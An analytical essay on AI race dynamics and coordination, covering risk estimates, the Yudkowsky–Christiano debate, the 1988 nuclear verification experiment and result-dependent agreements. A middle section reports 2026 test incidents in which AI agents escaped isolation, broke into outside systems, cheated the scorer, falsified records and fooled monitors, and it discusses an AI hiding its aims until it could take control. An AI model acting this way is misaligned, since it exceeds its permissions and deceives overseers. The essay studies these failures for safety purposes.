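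This result depends on two assumptions. One is that X can't influence Y. If waiting by X would lead Y to wait as well, the catastrophe matters to X's choice again. The other is that hurrying adds no danger. If X could launch first only by cutting its tests and raising the risk to 35%, it would expect to lose 250 and would do better to wait.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge described his dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change before anyone can foresee its effects, but by the time those effects are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He advised preferring choices that people could correct later.

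*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a model to show why it is hard to choose the right rule early on, when the risk is unknown. Developers who skip safety precautions work faster but may suffer a disaster that wipes out their gains. If skipping precautions makes them 1.5 times as fast and the final prize is close, developers as a group do better by taking precautions once the risk of disaster exceeds 33%. Without regulation, they keep skipping them until the risk reaches about 78%. Requiring precautions therefore helps between those two figures, but makes developers worse off below 33%. A regulator needs to know the risk to choose the right rule, but may not learn it until developers have already taken it.

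### What four more generations would cost

X and Y needed four on-trend generations before they could make a deal. If each generation carries a 5% chance of permanent disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in four generations is 1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or 18.5%. At 1% per generation, it is 3.9%. If a disaster destroys the whole prize of 100, the average loss over the four generations is 18.5 at the higher risk and 3.9 at the lower. The deal then saves the 10 that X and Y would lose by racing on, and avoids any risk that later generations would bring. The loss from a disaster would be far greater if it also killed people.

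Rivals who agree about this risk may not need the lesson to reach a deal, even if they disagree about who would win. Suppose X and Y both expect the race to last four generations, with a 5% risk in each. Both then expect the race to produce a winner in only 81.5% of cases. If it does, X puts its own chance of being that winner at 82%, while Y puts X's chance at 58%. Racing is worth about 62 to X and 29 to Y, so any deal that gives X between 62 and 71 leaves both better off, and they could sign it on the first day. With these numbers, a deal is possible if both put the risk at about 3% or more per generation.

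Slowing AI development reduces the total risk only if researchers use the extra time to make later models safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes the danger of each advance from the danger of each month that a model is in use. By itself, delay leaves the danger per advance unchanged and adds months of danger from use.

Gan calculates the benefit of delay in a scenario based on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. If the developer proceeds at full speed, the chance of catastrophe over the takeoff period is 75%. It could instead use all its computing power for safety research for a time, then follow the original schedule late. Because its computing power quadruples each year, a one-year delay would let it follow that schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half, leaving more for safety research. A version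 of this plan would cut the risk to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

The 8% figure is based only on the assumption that safety research is productive enough for the plan to stay within a monthly risk limit and finish no more than a year late. No plan could do both if the research were less than 57% as productive as assumed in the scenario, and nobody has measured how productive it is. Rivals who agree that safety matters may still disagree about what a year's delay would achieve.

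### What survival proves

Rivals are likely to disagree about the risk itself, and a few successful generations will do little to settle the argument. After four generations without a disaster, the 95% confidence upper bound on the risk per generation is about 53%. After ten, it is still about 26%, because at that risk a run of ten successes happens 5% of the time.

Suppose X thinks the risk is 1% per generation and Y thinks it is 5%. Ten safe generations are about 90% likely if X is right and 60% likely if Y is, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Reaching a ratio of 20 would take 73 safe generations. Even that assumes each generation is equally dangerous, but people usually worry that more capable models will be more dangerous. A safe result may also be partly luck, as American planners found at the Bravo nuclear test, after the wind had carried most of the fallout from the earlier Mike test out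 to sea.

Disasters that kill everyone create a further problem, because observers exist only where such a disaster hasn't happened. Imagine 1,000 worlds that each set out to build ten generations of AI. About 904 survive if the risk of extinction is 1% per generation, and about 599 if it is 5%. Either way, the survivors see ten successes. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) called the missing part of such a record an anthropic shadow.

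Philosophers disagree about what survivors should conclude from their survival. If survivors must take their own existence for granted, ten successes have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they are no evidence that the risk is low. If survivors may consider that more worlds survive when the risk is low, the ratio is again 1.5. In both cases, near misses are better evidence than a count of survivals, because people live to record them and can study their causes.

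### Whether the decisive attempt comes only once

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, don't think that studying near misses will be enough. The core of their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. If progress continues, developers will build AI that could take control from humanity if it tried.
2. They can't safely find out by experiment whether such an AI would try, because if it would, the experiment is the disaster.
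3. They must therefore rely on methods that they tested on weaker AI, which had no realistic chance of taking control.
4. Those methods will probably fail when the AI does have that chance. Today's training produces systems whose motives nobody chose, and engineers rarely solve a hard new problem at the first attempt.
5. After a failure of this kind, nobody gets a second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers can test every part on the ground, but they can't bring the probe back when something goes wrong in space.

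The usual reply is that researchers can prepare for the decisive attempt, even though it comes only once. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this point in 2022 in response to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's argument. He argued that weaker systems will cheat, deceive people and ignore limits first, when the damage is small, and that researchers can try remedies on the next model. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment rests on the same hope. If progress is gradual, the last model before the decisive one will be only slightly weaker.

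A slightly weaker AI may behave quite differently from a stronger one. An AI that wants control but would lose a fight for it has a reason to cooperate until it can win, so a small gain in ability could change its behaviour greatly. A defender of the reply can answer that many models would have to judge correctly when they could win, and that some would probably act too early and be caught.

Both sides therefore expect failures in weaker systems. They disagree mainly about the fourth premise, especially whether remedies that work on those systems will still work on stronger ones.

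### The security incidents of 2026

In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged the 2023 call for a pause on large AI experiments premature, because more powerful systems had since caused no significant harm. A month later, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

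Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had broken into outside systems during tests that one of its partners had built. Anthropic's instructions described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents.

These were near misses of the kind that Christiano's side predicted. The companies could study what had gone wrong because the models were too weak, or too narrowly focused on the test, to stop them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Training had also rewarded some forms of cheating.

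Anthropic identified two faults: a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and a habit of explaining away evidence that the surroundings were real. It also concluded that it had made a mistake in training Claude Mythos 5, the worst offender, by leaving out some exercises that reward a model for stopping at a boundary. It had done so partly because it feared the exercises were making the model lazy and partly because employees found the version without them more useful.

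In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It revised this view in September, after rerunning parts of the records with altered evidence and examining the models' internal activity. The models' actions had produced the evidence, but interpreting it took weeks of study. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe this mixture of doing and waiting, and a developer that rushes to the next generation skips the waiting.

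Some of the lessons could have been learned without an incident. Anthropic later trained a model on tasks known to reward cheating and put it through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the ordinary Claude models did. Researchers could have run such an experiment before the incident, but nobody had thought of the scenario. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution.

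### What the companies changed

Both companies isolated their tests more thoroughly and began to monitor far more of their models' activity. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic also now requires outside testers to check that a task is solvable before they run it. OpenAI expects staff to pause any activity that sets off its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety document.

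The incidents slowed both companies, contrary to the prediction from Tan's model. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks, according to The Stack, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Anthropic paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. But each company acted alone, and Anthropic had resumed most of this training by the end of August. Anthropic also called for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow the whole industry, which suggests it didn't expect voluntary pauses to be enough.

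### Whether the lessons carry over

Better procedures are the most likely of these changes to remain useful with stronger systems, because clear rules about who must respond to a warning don't depend on how capable the model is. OpenAI staff had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't grasp their significance. The company also had monitors that it hadn't applied to these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it made that calculation after tuning them to catch this sort of behaviour.

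Monitoring may carry over less well. One of Anthropic's AI monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing around the model was real. When researchers removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half. OpenAI's agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done to deceive the automatic scorer. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. A more capable model that wanted to deceive its developers might falsify records well enough to hide an incident altogether.

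The evidence about the models' own behaviour is the hardest to extend. In a simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is a real improvement if the models behave the same way outside the simulation, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic warns that future models may recognise tests and behave better in them. Lower rates of harmful action in the next generation would then be likely both if the remedy had worked and if the models had become better at recognising tests, so they would barely help us decide between Christiano's view and that of Yudkowsky and Soares.

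Outsiders can't yet settle the matter either. METR had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and its review didn't cover OpenAI's planned remedies. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether such remedies address the root causes, work that could take weeks or months.

Learning from weaker systems also requires people to notice a failure before stronger ones arrive. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, after a first search of its records missed it. At the pace METR reported in November, the length of task that AI can complete would double about twice in those seven months.

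## Joint experiments and agreements that depend on results

Rivals who disagree about a fact could find the answer together instead of racing to find it first. X and Y, for example, could pay for one large training run and bargain over the result. A joint experiment can replace a race if it meets four conditions:

1. It answers the question that is keeping the rivals from a deal.
2. It costs less than racing, counting the risk of disaster as a cost.
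3. Both sides trust the way they measure the result.
4. It doesn't give either side the advantage they are competing for.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried something like this in 1988, when their scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites.

### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they were complying, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty, and throughout the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. American scientists had to estimate the size of Soviet tests from distant tremors.

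As van der Vink and Paine explain in *The Politics of Verification* (1993), these estimates had two sources of error. Random errors meant that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Americans had also fitted their formula to tests in places where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves, so it overestimated the size of explosions elsewhere, putting an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. Combining three kinds of seismic wave would have cut the random error from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.5, but no number of readings could correct the formula without explosions of known size at the Soviet site.

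The Reagan administration preferred another method, CORRTEX. Engineers lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and they estimated the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened. The administration said CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but a one-metre error in the measured distance to the bomb could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

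The two governments agreed to try out their methods on one explosion in Nevada in August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, in September. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while the Soviet Union's distant seismic stations gave 140, the planned yield. The Soviet news agency TASS announced that an American instrument had registered a violation by the United States. But CORRTEX may have worked as well as its supporters claimed, since with an error factor of 1.3 it would read 155 or more for a 140-kiloton explosion about 22% of the time.

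After the second explosion, the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective (Reagan Library, 1988). The two sides then wrote rules that allowed both methods for tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it took effect that December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiments with making this possible.

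The Nevada explosion cost $25 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. That was within the usual range for the site, where the 15 to 20 other tests each year cost $10 million to $60 million apiece. Each side brought its own instruments, so neither had to take the other's word for the result. The instruments measured the size of the explosion, not how the bomb worked, so neither side gained much of a military advantage. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories also met and worked together for the first time. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered this more important than the measurements, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

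Measurement may not have been what was holding up the treaty. Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials who opposed further limits on testing exaggerated the problem to delay them. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some of his former colleagues saw the limitations of CORRTEX as virtues. CORRTEX needs a cable next to the bomb, so it can't detect a secret test, and discussing it left less time to discuss a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine weren't neutral, since both worked for organisations that had helped set up seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had also concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

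The experiment didn't replace a race either. The two countries carried out about 500 underground explosions between 1976, when they began observing the limit, and 1990. Each already knew the size of its own tests, and the experiment helped the other country check that figure. X and Y, by contrast, disagree about something that neither of them knows.

### Why rivals neglect or hide results

Parties that see each other's results may do too little research, because each would rather let the others pay for it. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004), several players choose between a safe activity and a risky one that may never pay anything. The players all see each other's results, and none of them gains by being first.

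Suppose four laboratories can work on an unproven safety method or on ordinary projects worth half as much as the method would be if it worked. If the method can work, a laboratory would need ten years on average to get it working, and all four discount the future at 10% a year. They start out thinking the method has a 50% chance of working, and become more doubtful as time passes without success. In Keller and colleagues' model, laboratories seeking the best outcome for the group would keep trying until that chance had fallen to 17%. Laboratories that consider only their own interests would give up at 33%, as one working alone would. If the method does work, the cooperating laboratories will discover this 80% of the time and the others only 50%.

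Keller and colleagues found that players can partly solve this problem by taking turns making smaller and smaller contributions. Nobody is ever the last to contribute, so each player has a reason to contribute to get the others to do the same. Together they learn almost as much as they would by cooperating, though more slowly. Two countries could run a joint AI project similarly, each paying for its next stage only after the other has finished one.

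Direct competitors have a further reason not to share, because they benefit when a rival wastes its time. *The Role of Information in Competitive Experimentation* (Akcigit and Liu, 2011) takes its main example from drug companies, which try 5,000 to 10,000 compounds for every five or so that reach human trials. Each company keeps its failures to itself, so others spend years and millions on the same dead ends. In the paper's model, a firm that reaches a dead end moves to a safer project without telling its rival, because it doesn't want competition there. Even slight competition over the safer project causes large losses. Besides repeating dead ends, the weaker firm may abandon a good project too early, because it can't tell whether a silent rival has failed or is just making slow progress.

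Akcigit and Liu propose that a third party collect money from both firms in advance and pay them for reporting failures. Suppose X and Y are equally likely to be the first to discover that a training method is useless. If the firm that discovers this keeps quiet, it gains 3 and the other wastes 8, so each loses 2.5 on average. If each instead pays 2 into a fund that gives 4 to the first to report the failure, a firm gains more by reporting than the 3 it would gain by keeping quiet. On average, each firm gets back the 2 it paid in and avoids the loss of 2.5.

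An AI version of the fund would have to check the reports. Otherwise a developer could declare a promising method useless, collect the payment, and continue working on the method alone. Checking a failure may also require the developer to reveal how it ran the experiment, which could help its rival even more than the result would.

### What has been tried or proposed for AI

Government AI institutes have tested models together since 2024. That November, institutes from ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, formed an international network. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint exercise, on a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. The British and American institutes also jointly tested one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model before release. Joint tests can establish what a particular model can do and whether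 two laboratories get the same results from testing it, but they can't settle the returns to scale, because the institutes don't choose which models are built. China was not a founding member, so the exercises didn't include the rival that matters most to the United States.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with misuse. The exercise took little effort and revealed little confidential information, because both companies were already selling the models. For the same reason, neither company could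 learn from it about work the other hadn't released. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying the team had broken the terms of service. OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba said the two events were unrelated.

Other proposals take CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, as a model. CERN's members share machines that none of them would build alone, publish what they find and do no military work. Discovering a particle gives no country an advantage over another, so they have little reason to fight over the results. Advanced AI is different, and the proposals deal with this in different ways:

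- **A shared safety laboratory.** Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, suggest giving safety researchers from many countries access to large amounts of computing power and advanced models. The laboratory could settle whether a safety method works on today's systems, but only if companies lend it their best ones.
- **A single developer.** In a 2023 proposal called MAGIC, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis would give one international laboratory the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. It could study the returns to scale and even takeoff speed without a race. But the members would first have to agree on who controls the resulting system, which is most of what they were competing for.
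- **A regional laboratory.** In February 2025 the European Commission compared its plan for very large AI computing centres to CERN. The plan is meant to help Europe catch up, so it would add a competitor to the race.

American and Chinese officials have so far agreed to talk. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out on 17 November, two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, that the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel they had agreed on in September, or what would happen after an alert.

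The United States tightened limits on China's access to AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. Neither government has announced a joint test.

American and Chinese institutes could begin by separately testing the same model, one that anyone can download, and comparing results. They would learn whether their measurements agree, much as those from two sets of instruments did in Nevada. The test would cost little, and neither side would learn anything about the other's secret models.

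| Arrangement | Questions it could settle | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing by government institutes | What an existing model can do | China is outside the original group |
| Companies testing each other's models | How a rival's public models behave | The best models may be internal |
| Shared safety laboratory | Whether a safety method works on current models | Companies must lend their best models |
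| Single international developer | Returns to scale, perhaps takeoff speed | Members must share control |
| US–China talks | So far, none | Neither side has agreed to measure anything |

To settle a dispute about returns to scale, X and Y need to train a larger model than anyone has trained before. In the earlier example of two curves, a model with ten times the computing power of the largest one tested would answer about 213 of 1,000 questions if the open curve is right and about 144 if the capped one is. A joint run of that size would nearly always show which curve is right.

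But the result would shift the balance of power between X and Y. X has more chips, so steep returns would strengthen its position, and it might then demand everything it could get. Both may still want the run, since each expects the result to prove the other wrong. They would be wise to agree before the run on what happens afterward.

### Agreeing before the answer is known

X and Y can't agree on a fixed split because X thinks returns are probably steep and Y thinks they are probably shallow. They could instead agree that X takes 90 if returns prove steep and 50 if they prove shallow.

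| | If returns are steep | If returns are shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Racing is worth to X | 85 | 45 |
| The agreement gives X | 90 | 50 |
| Racing is worth to Y | 5 | 45 |
| The agreement gives Y | 10 | 50 |

Each side gets 5 more from the agreement than from racing, whether or not the returns are steep, so each should sign whatever it believes about them. X, which is 80% sure that they are steep, expects to get 82 from the agreement and 77 from racing. Y expects 42 from the agreement and 37 from racing. If each has to pay 2 for a joint training run to find out whether the returns are steep, each still gains 3.

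Businesses make agreements like this when a buyer and seller disagree about what a company is worth. In an earn-out, the buyer pays more later if the company's profits reach a target. A Delaware judge observed in 2009 that earn-outs often turn a disagreement about price into a lawsuit about the outcome. AI rivals would face the same risk of disputes over results, possibly without a court to settle them.

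X and Y would first have to define "steep" in a way that both could measure. They might call returns steep if the jointly trained model answers at least 179 of the 1,000 questions correctly, halfway between the two predictions. Chance would put the score on the wrong side of that threshold less than 1% of the time. But if the untampered score is 144, anyone who can add 35 correct answers can move 40% of the prize from Y to X. X and Y could remove this jump by letting X's share rise steadily, from 50% at a score of 144 to 90% at a score of 213. The same 35 answers would then move only 20% of the prize, but chance would matter more, because a typical variation of 12 questions would move about 7%.

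In 1988 American officials could treat a reading above 150 kilotons as unimportant because little depended on it. If 40% of a very large prize had depended on the reading, the two sides would have argued over every detail of the measurement, including the cable.

X and Y would also try to influence the model itself. Y wants a low score, which is easy to get by choosing poor settings. Lourie and colleagues found that too little tuning could hide a scaling law completely. One defence is to let each side train its own version with the same computing power and count the better score, so that Y gains nothing by failing on purpose. X wants a high score and might train the model on the test questions. To prevent this, both sides could contribute questions and keep them sealed until training ends, though each would still know its own. A neutral group could write the questions instead.

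Even an undisputed result helps only if both sides then keep the agreement. Under the 90-and-50 agreement, each side does 5 better by complying than by returning to the race, whatever the result. X and Y may be tempted to bet more. If X took 95 for steep returns and 40 for shallow ones, both would expect to do better than under the original terms, X getting 84 on average and Y 49. But if returns proved shallow, X could get 45 by racing instead of 40 by complying, so it would have a reason to break the agreement. If nobody can enforce an agreement, it has to keep X's share between 85 and 95 in the steep case and between 45 and 55 in the shallow one.

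This protection disappears if X's lead keeps growing while they wait for the result. If X's chance of winning under steep returns rises to 98%, racing is worth 93 to it, and it will no longer accept 90. X and Y would therefore have to stop racing during the joint experiment, or make X's share depend on the size of its lead as well as on the result.

They must also agree on how each result would affect the race. Suppose Y thinks X would win only 70% of the time even with steep returns. Y would still sign, because it expects returns to be shallow and so expects 42 from the agreement and 41 from racing. But if returns turned out to be steep, Y would value racing at 25 and refuse to accept 10, so the agreement would only have delayed the dispute until Y knew the result had gone against it.

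Companies could make such promises more binding by exchanging shares or options whose value depends on the result, although competition law might forbid it. States could put chips in a neutral country, to be divided once the result is known. Neither arrangement would be much help if the winner became powerful enough to ignore it. Result-dependent terms solve the problem of differing beliefs, but not the commitment problem that Fearon identified.

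Rivals who agree about the odds and dislike risk don't need such terms, because a fixed split spares them both the gamble.

### Limits under which nobody runs the experiment

Rivals could also agree not to run the experiment, as Vannevar Bush suggested for the hydrogen bomb in 1952. Under a limit on the computing power anyone may use for training, X and Y would still disagree about what training beyond the limit would produce. But they would only have to agree on whether somebody had broken the limit, not on the result of an experiment.

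Their disagreement still makes the limit hard to negotiate. X values racing at 77 and Y at 37, a total of 114, so no permanent freeze can satisfy both if they care only about winning and the cost of racing. A freeze becomes possible if both also fear a disaster. In the earlier example, agreeing on a risk of about 3% in each generation of models was enough. The case for a limit therefore depends less on the returns to scale than on whether the rivals take the same view of the danger.

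Governments can weaken a limit as they write it, as happened with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The head of the American arms control agency recommended a ceiling of 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Overnight, his defence secretary insisted on at least 150. Van der Vink and Paine think the United States chose that figure mainly because it would interfere least with American weapons work. The treaty also delayed the limit for almost two years, and both countries used the time for a burst of large tests. The director of an American weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had provided enough data for a new generation of warheads. If governments announced a ceiling on AI training a year in advance, developers would have a similar reason to start their largest runs before it took effect.

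A ceiling on computing power also loosens over time. If AI software keeps becoming 2.5 times as efficient each year, developers will be able to do almost a hundred times as much within the same limit after five years, and could gradually run the experiment the ceiling was meant to prevent without breaking the rules. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 would therefore restrict research on better algorithms as well as ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect a few people working on an idea than to count chips.

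A limit could also change with events. In 1992 the US Congress paused nuclear testing for nine months, allowed at most 15 tests over the following three and a half years, and ordered testing to stop at the end of 1996 unless another country tested after that date. The condition was easy to apply because any nuclear explosion large enough to matter would be hard to hide. An AI agreement could similarly lift its limit if anyone exceeded it, provided inspectors could detect large training runs.

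It could also raise the ceiling in small steps, with a joint run at each new level and no further increase until the model had passed agreed safety tests. X and Y would then learn about the returns to scale together and could stop if they didn't like the results. They would still have to agree on what counts as passing. If one of them believes that a dangerous model would behave well in tests, it will refuse the next step whatever the score.
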